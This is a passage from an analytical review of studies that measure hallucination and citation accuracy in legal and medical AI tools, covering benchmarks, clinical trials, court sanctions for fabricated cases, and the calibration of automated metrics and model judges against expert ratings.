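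The scores also contain some noise. When asked about limits on campaign contributions, ChatGPT did not try to answer and referred the user to official sources. The evaluators still gave it about half a point on average, and Vals AI could not explain why. Vals AI does not report how often the evaluators agreed.

The products missing from the study may matter more than any of this. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in Vals AI's earlier study chose not to appear in this one. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent. If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be higher than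 a typical product's. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

These results cannot be compared with the 2024 rates. An answer with small factual errors could still earn two points out of three, but under the 2024 rule, every answer with a false statement would have counted as hallucinated. An accuracy of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. If each answer had a single whole-number score, an average of 80% could mean that one answer in five scored zero and the rest were perfect, or that three in five lost one point each and the rest were perfect.

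Vals AI's questions also specified where to look, for example in federal case law, which left the products less research to do. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, an overview republished by the online journal LLRX, concludes that the best legal tools hallucinate 15% to 25% of the time. That range seems to count Vals AI's missing points as hallucinated answers, which they are not.

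Researchers can also test a tool by looking at what people produce with it. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of late-2024 tools with 127 upper-level law students. Each student completed six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomly chose which tool went with which assignment.

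Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six assignments. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports gains of 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence that either tool made it more accurate was mixed, and neither improved the work on the one contract-drafting task, a non-disclosure agreement.

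The finished assignments contained three hallucinations when students used Vincent AI and 11 when they used o1-preview. If every student completed all six assignments, students used each tool for about 254 of them, so roughly 1% and 4% contained a hallucination. The difference is consistent with retrieval reducing hallucinations, but the two tools also differed in many other ways.

vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, went further. In vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), it announced that its tool had hallucinated even less than the students had without AI. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* described the two amounts as roughly the same, which is the safer reading with only three hallucinations to go on. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their products but did not fund the trial.

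These rates measure errors in the students' finished work, so they aren't directly comparable with the much worse 17% to 33% in Magesh and colleagues' 2024 study, which rated the tools' own answers. The students could check and correct those answers before handing in their work, and some assignments needed little legal research. A law firm can use the trial to judge what to expect from junior staff who use such tools.

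Hardly any recent public ratings cover the current products of the two largest publishers, partly because testing is laborious and partly because vendors control access. Stanford HAI describes how the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product without developing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the 2024 study with caution because the products have since changed. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors from such a tool can still reach a filing, though not how often this happens.

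Some newer tests look at whole briefs. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A rater who checked only whether each statement was true and had a source would miss the first two faults.

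### What reaches the courts

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts have since quoted the line to other lawyers. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI.

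Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. By November 2026, according to Hicks, it listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. Most involved people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. In October 2025, Vals AI had cited over 370 reported incidents involving practitioners. The two figures may come from different lists, but the number has clearly grown quickly.

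The count can grow without the tools becoming less reliable, because more people use AI to prepare filings, and judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

It also captures invented cases much better than other errors, such as misstating what a real case held. A clerk who looks up an invented case finds nothing, and can confirm with a few more searches that it doesn't exist. Free software can do the first check automatically. But if a brief cites *Robers* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held, the clerk finds a real decision with the right name, date and subject, and has to read it closely to discover the mistake. Opposing lawyers may do that for a case that matters to the outcome, but probably not for every citation in a long brief.

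Even when somebody notices a misgrounded citation, it may never enter the database. An invented case is strong evidence that a person relied on AI, because lawyers rarely make up cases themselves. But lawyers have always misread real cases, and some overstate their holdings on purpose. The other side will usually just argue that the court in *Robers* held the opposite, and the judge may agree without asking what caused the error. The judge then writes a decision that rejects a weak argument and doesn't mention AI. If the parties settle first, there may be no decision.

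The gap is especially important for tools that retrieve real documents. Most of the published errors from Lexis+ AI and Westlaw involved real cases, so a lawyer could have copied them into a brief and a search for nonexistent cases would not have caught them. As more lawyers check that their citations exist before filing, there could be fewer new decisions about invented cases while briefs continue to cite real cases for things they never held.

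## What clinicians found when they rated medical answers

Kim and colleagues ran the same models on the same medical questions with and without retrieved passages, so they could see what retrieval changed. The legal studies couldn't show this because they compared finished products that differed in much besides their documents. Kim and colleagues also controlled the whole system, so their experts could follow the evidence from the retriever to the citations and into the answer.

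With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. Doctors at a German hospital found that a chatbot's answers improved when they gave it the hospital's own information for patients. The two studies used different questions, documents and rating rules, which probably explains most of the difference in their results.

### From 16 passages to one answer

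Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answer 200 patient and exam-style questions with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. The retriever searched 23.9 million research articles in the PubMed index, 18 textbooks, clinical guidelines, a medical reference work and Wikipedia, and passed the top 16 passages to the model.

Nine medical students and nine residents or fellows made 80,482 judgements. The study's other counts multiply out to exactly this total:

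| Judgement | How many |
|---|---|
| Does this passage support this must-have statement? | 1,924 statements × 16 passages = 30,784 |
| Does this reference come from this passage? | 1,627 references × 16 passages = 26,032 |
| Is this statement in the answer factual? | 15,970 |
| Does this answer contain this must-have statement? | 1,924 statements × 4 answers = 7,696 |

Linking these judgements shows how much of the essential information remained after each step. A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least part of one must-have statement.

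| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Must-have statements that the retrieved passages supported | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Must-have statements that the cited passages supported | 30.6% | 22.1% |

Both models chose relevant passages about twice as often as random selection would have, but most of the passages they cited were still irrelevant. A passage can fully support the sentence that cites it and still count as irrelevant here because the sentence isn't essential to the answer, so this result doesn't mean that most of the citations were misgrounded.

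Some citations were bad, though. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but didn't examine which doses were safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer.

The models also cited documents that the retriever had not supplied, including some that the team could not trace. If the references the team looked up are typical, about 1.5% of all references from GPT-4o and 27% of all those from Llama may be fabricated.

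The fall in GPT-4o's factuality from 68% to 62% means 12 more answers had an error, so chance could account for some of it. The measure is strict, because answers averaged about 20 rated statements each and an answer failed if a rater judged even one of them non-factual. Retrieval also lowered completeness, by up to 5.3 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues found that statements citing irrelevant passages were less often factual. This doesn't prove the passages caused the errors, since a difficult question could lead to both bad retrieval and a bad answer. The evidence on omissions is stronger because the researchers compared the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. When the retriever missed the supporting evidence, or the model didn't cite it, the model sometimes left out a fact that it had included when answering without retrieval.

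### Better retrieval and newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are old models, and the retrieval system was basic. In the December 2026 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues therefore report tests of an improved system on nine models, including GPT-5.4.

The improved system makes two changes. The model first answers the question without retrieved passages, and the retriever searches with that answer instead of the question. This helps when the evidence doesn't resemble the question, for example when a diagnosis depends on a finding that the patient never mentions. A filter trained on the experts' relevance judgements then removes passages that seem irrelevant.

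The team tested the system on 2,374 multiple-choice medical questions. They also gave four of the models 1,278 cases published in American Medical Association journals, each with a question about the diagnosis or the best next step. Software could score both sets because each question had one right option. The table shows the percentage of right answers for four of the nine models.

| Model | Questions: no retrieval | Basic | Improved | Cases: no retrieval | Basic | Improved |
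|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Improved retrieval beat basic retrieval for all nine models. It also beat no retrieval for all but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4 was clearly less accurate with basic retrieval than with none. With improved retrieval, it still scored one point lower than with none, though that difference could be due to chance.

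Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what common medical sources contain, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. This is plausible for questions whose answers were available when developers trained the model. But the tests hardly covered the material for which retrieval is most useful in medicine, such as last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. Retrieval also gives readers sources to check, even if it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

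Experts rated a small part of the new results, all of it produced by Llama 3.1 8B. In the model's answers to 45 of the published cases, 91.1% of statements were factual with improved retrieval, 87.4% with basic retrieval and 88.8% with none. These differences are too small to be reliable. Even after filtering, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant.

Searching with the model's own first answer can also reinforce a mistake. In one case involving a child, Llama initially favoured parvovirus infection, so the retriever looked for evidence about parvovirus. It found nothing on the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a disease spread by ticks.

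When dermatologists reviewed Llama's suggested diagnoses for 40 hospital patients, at least one of the top three was appropriate for 34 patients with improved retrieval, 30 with basic retrieval and 29 with none. But each version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40. A slightly better average may therefore not mean fewer of the errors that would hurt patients most.

### When the documents come from the hospital

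In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT in consultations before hip replacement surgery at the Charité hospital in Berlin. After a doctor explained the operation and its risks, the patient could ask questions. The doctor typed them into ChatGPT word for word and read the replies aloud.

Twelve patients used ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. Another 12 used a version that could search a long document about the operation and the hospital's procedures, with instructions to rely only on that document. Doctors marked a full or partial hallucination in 15 of the 39 answers from ordinary ChatGPT (38%) and in 5 of the 52 answers from the version with the document (10%). They also scored the second version higher for relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness, use of evidence and length. The doctors corrected the errors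 before the consultation ended.

The difference is large, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Each group's patients asked their own questions, so the two versions answered different sets of questions. The team assigned patients in order of arrival, not at random. The doctors who identified the errors were present, so they would have known which version produced each answer.

The standard of accuracy also favoured the version with the document, because the doctors checked answers against the hospital's internal procedures as well as a national guideline and a professional association's answers to common questions. Ordinary ChatGPT had no way of knowing the hospital's own rules. If a patient asked when she could go home, it might give a figure that is normal for German hospitals but wrong for this one, and the doctors could reasonably mark the answer as inaccurate. The test is therefore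 a fair one of usefulness to that hospital's patients, but a weaker one of whether retrieval improves a model's medical knowledge.

A Mayo Clinic study found even higher accuracy, although it can't show that retrieval was the reason. For *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about recovery after surgery and compared three systems built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One retrieved text passages. Another used a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between items, such as a symptom and the complication it may signal. The third combined both. Three clinicians rated all 750 answers without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided whether each was correct.

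| Questions | Combined system correct | Passages correct | Graph correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recovery (200) | 199 | 197 | 99 |
| Emergencies (20) | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Unrelated to surgery (30) | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| All (250) | 242 | 237 | 140 |

The graph did badly partly because patients' wording often didn't match its medical vocabulary. A patient who asks "can I have a glass of wine?" may not use any term in the graph. The combined system beat the passage system on only five questions, which could be chance. On 112 questions it gave the passage system's answer, as its rules required when its own attempt failed.

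The study's results show that retrieving passages worked better than retrieving from this particular graph. Prabha and colleagues conclude that retrieval accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, but all three systems retrieved information. The study did not test Gemini without retrieval, so its results can't show how many of the 197 routine questions Gemini would have answered correctly without it.

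The near-perfect score on routine questions came from a test in which every routine question had an answer in the documents the systems searched, because the team took its reference answers from those documents. The team also used 50 of the 250 questions to choose the systems' settings and then included them in the final test. The results on emergency questions are more worrying. The correct response was to tell the patient to seek urgent help, and the two better systems failed to do this properly on five of 20 questions.

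### Why the studies disagree about retrieval

The following table sets out the main differences between the three studies.

| | Kim and colleagues | Donner and colleagues | Prabha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General patient questions and exam questions | Patients' own questions before hip surgery | Questions that the team wrote about recovery |
| Documents | Tens of millions of articles and passages | One hospital document | One collection of recovery advice |
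| Comparison | Same model without documents | Same model without documents | Other retrieval systems |
| Standard | Expert answers or established medical knowledge | Guideline, association advice and hospital procedures | Answers taken from the searched documents |
| An answer fails if | Any statement is non-factual | A doctor marks a full or partial hallucination | At least two of three clinicians call it incorrect |

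The document collection probably matters most. Nearly everything in a hospital's information for hip patients is relevant to someone about to have the operation. But in a collection of tens of millions of texts, the retriever has far more chances to return something that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

The type of question matters too. Patients preparing for surgery tend to ask about things the hospital has already written down, and the model has no access to the local details without the document. Exam questions test standard medical knowledge, much of which a large model has already learned. They also often require several steps of reasoning, so the evidence for the answer may not resemble the question.

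The rating rules may have widened the difference between the results. Kim and colleagues' raters judged factuality without seeing the reference list and counted unverifiable statements as non-factual. A true but obscure finding from a retrieved paper could therefore have lost marks, while a commonplace statement from memory would have passed. The Berlin study's rule instead favoured answers based on retrieved text, because an answer that repeated the hospital's document would almost always agree with the standard.

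The gain that Vollmer and colleagues found on oral cancer fits this explanation, because their reference answers came from the same guideline that the systems could search.

No study changed one of these factors at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. A simple test would have doctors rate each of Donner and colleagues' answers twice, once against the hospital's procedures and once against general medical knowledge, without knowing which version wrote it. If the advantage of retrieval mostly disappears under the second standard, it came mostly from local information.

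People can also prefer a system with retrieval for reasons other than accuracy. The patients in Berlin were more satisfied with the version that used the hospital's document, but most patients in the study would still have chosen a doctor with less accurate information over a more accurate chatbot on its own. Adiniaev and colleagues' review of Alzheimer's studies includes one system with retrieval, which 20 caregivers found easier to use than ChatGPT. The reviewers say the system improved usability but not accuracy. Retrieval may not explain the improvement, because the system ran on GPT-4 and the caregivers compared it with ChatGPT-3.5.

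### Whether references support medical statements

Kim and colleagues asked whether a cited passage contained essential information, but not whether it supported the sentence that cited it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system that checks for this support. It splits each answer into statements and compares every statement with the sources the model gave.

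The team tested seven models on 800 common medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. GPT-4o with web search did relatively well, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

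Given these two figures, GPT-4o probably produced some answers with many unsupported statements and others with none. If unsupported statements occurred independently, 51% of answers with just two statements would have at least one that was unsupported, and the share would be higher for medical answers, which are usually longer. A clinician who checks one citation and finds it sound therefore has some reason to trust the others in that answer, but the check doesn't show that the next answer is equally good.

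An earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers still included statements that the references didn't support.

Software made these judgements, but it agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, and doctors' own assessments supported the main findings. The models tested are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

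### Ratings of OpenEvidence and its rivals

OpenEvidence is a commercial tool that answers clinicians' questions and cites medical literature. American doctors send it more than a million questions a day, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the tool with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 of these questions, lightly reworded to protect privacy. All three general models could search the web, so the study compared products rather than testing retrieval.

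A total of 149 practising doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which systems had written them. For each of five qualities, they chose the better answer or called the two about equal. Each score in the table is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over its three opponents. The scores come from the main analysis, in which the doctors saw only the text of the answers.

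| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence won on every quality. When doctors compared its accuracy with GPT-5.5's, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 15% of the time, and rated the two equal in the rest. These comparisons don't measure how often OpenEvidence was right, since two answers rated equal could both be correct or both be wrong.

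The scores for source quality are particularly hard to interpret. The doctors in the main analysis did not see the citations, so they could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. OpenEvidence's lead in source quality was larger, at 59.3 points, in a separate group of 49 doctors who saw the citations. The citations may have helped these doctors judge the sources better, but they may also have revealed which product wrote the answer.

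The study also did not test whether the citations supported the text. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate five qualities, about half the time that physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues spent on a single answer. Two minutes is enough for a specialist to notice a wrong dose or an outdated treatment, but it leaves little time to open sources.

Length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score in those was −23.2. When its answer was longer, the score was +2.1, or roughly even. OpenEvidence also did better when its answers were longer, but it still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when they were shorter.

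OpenEvidence also had a stake in the result. It ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers worked for the company and the statistician analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the ratings. Registered users favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy by 33.8 points and other doctors favoured it by 22.6, so familiarity can explain only part of its lead.

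A study published in *Nature Medicine* the same month reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on two public sets of test questions and on 100 questions from practising doctors. A panel of three AI models graded the answers to the public questions. For the doctors' questions, three of 12 doctors rated each answer without knowing which system wrote it.

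OpenEvidence called for the journal to retract the paper. It argued that the general models had probably seen the public questions in training, and that the NYU team had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and the team's disclosures. The objection about training data is reasonable for the public questions but doesn't apply to the 100 new ones, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most compelling part of the study. UpToDate complained that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The same is true of Feng and colleagues' study, in which doctors compared two answers without a reference answer.

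Each study took its real questions from users of one kind of product. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence and report that the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Doctors may well ask each product the questions it handles best. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

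The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. On these questions, Feng and colleagues' doctors preferred OpenEvidence for accuracy by 14.1 points, while the NYU team's panel of AI models favoured the general systems. The two teams tested different versions of some models, but the choice of rater probably mattered too. Having the same doctors rate both sets of real questions, using the same scale and product versions, would settle much of the dispute.

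Smaller studies don't resolve the question either. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, specialists at several centres rated answers without knowing which system wrote them. They preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a medical AI system certified as a medical device in Europe. Breast cancer treatment often requires weighing the details of a case, and a general reasoning model may be better suited to that than a quick search for evidence.

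In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for advice on ten common conditions and told it where they worked. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but rated comprehensiveness lower. The raters were the study's own authors, and they did not compare OpenEvidence with another system. The more useful finding is that searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere, so a rating by American doctors may overstate how well the tool serves a clinician in Kenya or Uruguay.

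## Testing automated metrics and model judges against expert ratings

Kim and colleagues needed 80,482 expert judgements to rate 800 medical answers. A developer who changes a system every week can't pay for that each time, so most routine testing relies on software. The software may be a formula that compares texts, a small model trained to detect whether a source supports a claim, or a model judge. Its scores are useful only if they are close to the ratings experts would give the same answers.

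### How the metrics compute a score

The oldest metrics, such as ROUGE, count the words or sequences of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words instead, so a synonym can also raise the score. Neither metric measures whether a statement is true. An answer can share nearly every word with the reference but reverse its meaning with a "not".

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE can rank the worse of two systems well above the better one. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave several models the relevant legal texts and asked them questions about Korean fire-safety law. On one version of ROUGE, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 39 and GPT-4o scored 26. A model judge compared the same answers with official ones and passed 18% of Qwen3-8B's and 59% of GPT-4o's.

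RAGAS, an open-source set of metrics for RAG systems, uses a language model as the judge. To score faithfulness, the model splits the answer into claims, using the question to work out what words such as "it" refer to. It then decides whether each claim follows from the retrieved passages.

faithfulness = claims that the passages support ÷ all claims in the answer

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The system replies that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people on warfarin, that paracetamol is usually safer, and that the pharmacy will replace the tablets free of charge. If the passages support only the first two claims, faithfulness is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. An unsupported claim lowers the score by the same amount whether it is true or false, and harmless or dangerous.

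*Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* (Pérez, Giraldo-Forero and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAGAS measures answer relevance. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer would fit. Software then compares each question's embedding with that of the user's real question.

answer relevance = average similarity between the generated questions and the real one

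If three generated questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the original question, the score is their average, 0.8. The reply "Yes, ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" would probably score close to 1 because the question is easy to guess from it. That is reasonable for a measure of relevance, even though the advice could be fatal. A bigger fault is that a refusal scores badly even when it is the right response, because the question can't be guessed from "I can't help with that".

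Entailment models are smaller and cheaper than the language models used as judges. Developers train them on pairs of texts that people have labelled according to whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Given a passage and a claim, the model estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim. MiniCheck is an entailment model built to check claims against documents.

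A model judge follows written instructions, much as a human rater does. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used a RAGAS metric in which the judge compares an answer with a reference answer and scores it 0, 2 or 4. The judge does this twice, with the texts in different orders, because models can favour a text for its position. Software then averages the two scores and divides the result by four.

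### One judge compared with two people

Chae and colleagues took their questions from a government petition portal, where officers of South Korea's National Fire Agency had answered them and cited the relevant law. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is legally "windowless". GPT-4o acted as judge, with instructions to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the official one, and 0 otherwise.

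To test the judge, two of the researchers independently rated answers written by GPT-4o. They were not lawyers, but they had the official answer and the legal texts, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the human ratings, as percentages of all answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
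| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers (61.2% + 27.1%). They would have agreed on 55.3% by chance (0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

The judge rated 62.1% of the answers correct, while people rated 72.0% correct, even though the two agreed at a level that would please most researchers. The judge rejected 12 correct answers for every incorrect one it accepted, so its errors didn't cancel out. Raw agreement and kappa don't measure the direction of errors, so a study that uses a judge to report an accuracy rate needs to publish the whole table of judge ratings against human ratings.

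Chae and colleagues traced most of the wrongly failed answers to brief official replies. The judge, GPT-4o, treated the official reply as the complete truth and penalised answers that were more specific. The answers it wrongly passed were usually too general and left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry. GPT-4o was judging its own answers, but its strictness about extra detail outweighed any leniency towards them.

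This judge's passes were much more reliable than its fails. People agreed with 98.6% of its passes (61.2 ÷ 62.1) but only 71.5% of its fails (27.1 ÷ 37.9). A team could therefore accept the passes and have people read only the fails. They would read 38% of the answers and miss fewer than one bad answer per 100 answers tested. With a lenient judge, the team would instead accept the fails and have people read the passes.

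### Correcting the judge's error rate

If people have rated a sample, researchers can use it to correct the judge's figure for other answers. They need two rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 0.85.
- Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that the judge fails, here 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or 0.968.

Let p be the true share of correct answers. The judge passes most of the correct answers and a few of the incorrect ones, so its pass rate is:

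pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, p is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), which is 0.589 ÷ 0.818, or 72%.

The formula has to return 72% here, because both rates came from the same answers. It is useful for new answers that nobody has rated. In a more realistic test, GPT-4o answered from documents that a retriever had found, and the judge passed 44% of its answers. When GPT-4o was given the correct documents, the judge passed 59%. If the judge's error rates were the same in both tests, the corrected figures are about 50% and 68%, so imperfect retrieval lowered the result by about 18 percentage points, rather than the 15 suggested by the uncorrected figures.

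The correction most often fails when the judge's error rates differ between systems or sets of questions. Suppose two systems are both right 72% of the time, but one writes more detailed answers. Because the judge penalises detail, it might pass only 70% of that system's correct answers, which would give the system an overall pass rate of about 51%. A researcher who corrected this with the old sensitivity of 0.85 would get 59% and wrongly conclude that the detailed system was 13 points less accurate than the other. People therefore have to rate a sample of answers from every system in the comparison, and a new sample when the questions change.

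The correction is also unreliable if the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, and its pass rate contains no information about p.

The formula also can't remove the human raters' own mistakes. Cecil and Freedman found that a single rater caught only about a fifth of the faulty sections in medical answers. Correcting a judge against such raters would reproduce their estimate of the error rate, which is far too low. Even a perfect correction gives only the share of answers that are wrong and can't identify which ones.

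### Where judges come close to people

Han and colleagues at NVIDIA tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers. Three trained annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.80. Thirty-six of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average scores, and 27 also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

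The researchers checked agreement as well as correlation because a judge can rank answers correctly and still give them the wrong scores. In their example, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings but a kappa of only 0.45. A developer could still use such a judge to choose between two systems, but its scores would be useless for estimating accuracy.

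The test for human-level agreement is fairly loose. A model passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation came from only three pairs of people. Mixtral-8x22B, which had also written some of the answers, had the highest kappa, 0.813. A kappa slightly above the human average means the model was close to a typical annotator, not that it judged better than people.

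The reference answers probably made the task much easier. The judge only had to compare two texts, and people also tend to agree when they do this. The questions came from general reading tests, technical support and company documents, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would do in law or medicine, where somebody first has to establish the right answer.

Lawyers who review an answer about a contract often have no reference answer. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, built a judge for this situation. The team came from Robin AI, a legal technology company, and Amazon Web Services. They asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work and designed the judge to follow similar steps. It splits an answer into separate points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that the answer left out.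 The scores are:

- Correctness = correct points ÷ (correct + incorrect points)
- Precision = correct points ÷ (correct + irrelevant points)
- Recall = correct points ÷ (correct + missing points)
- Relevance = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one example, a user asked about the payment terms in a service agreement. The judge found two correct points, one irrelevant point about order forms and one missing point, that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Correctness is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2 ÷ 3, so relevance is 0.67. This relevance score includes completeness, which other studies score separately.

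The table shows how closely scores from several methods correlate with lawyers' scores. DeepEval is a general-purpose set of model-judge metrics, and its row shows the ones for correctness and answer relevance. The last row shows the best result from any metric that compares the answer with a reference answer. The other methods had no reference answer.

| Method | Correctness, company contracts | Correctness, public contracts | Relevance, company contracts | Relevance, public contracts |
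|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| DeepEval | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Best text comparison | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

LeMAJ beat the alternatives every time, but only one of its four correlations is strong, and that one may be partly due to how the researchers built the test. The models had made few errors on the public contracts, so the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers, written by hand, to the original 150. Deliberate errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. On the company contracts, LeMAJ's correctness score matched the lawyers' for 95% of answers. But typically more than 90% of answers were fully correct, so a program that gave every answer full marks would have done nearly as well.

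The evidence that the method helped the lawyers is clearer than the evidence that it could replace them. When two lawyers rated the separate points instead of giving the whole answer a score from 1 to 5, their raw agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study also agreed more on correctness when they rated smaller units.

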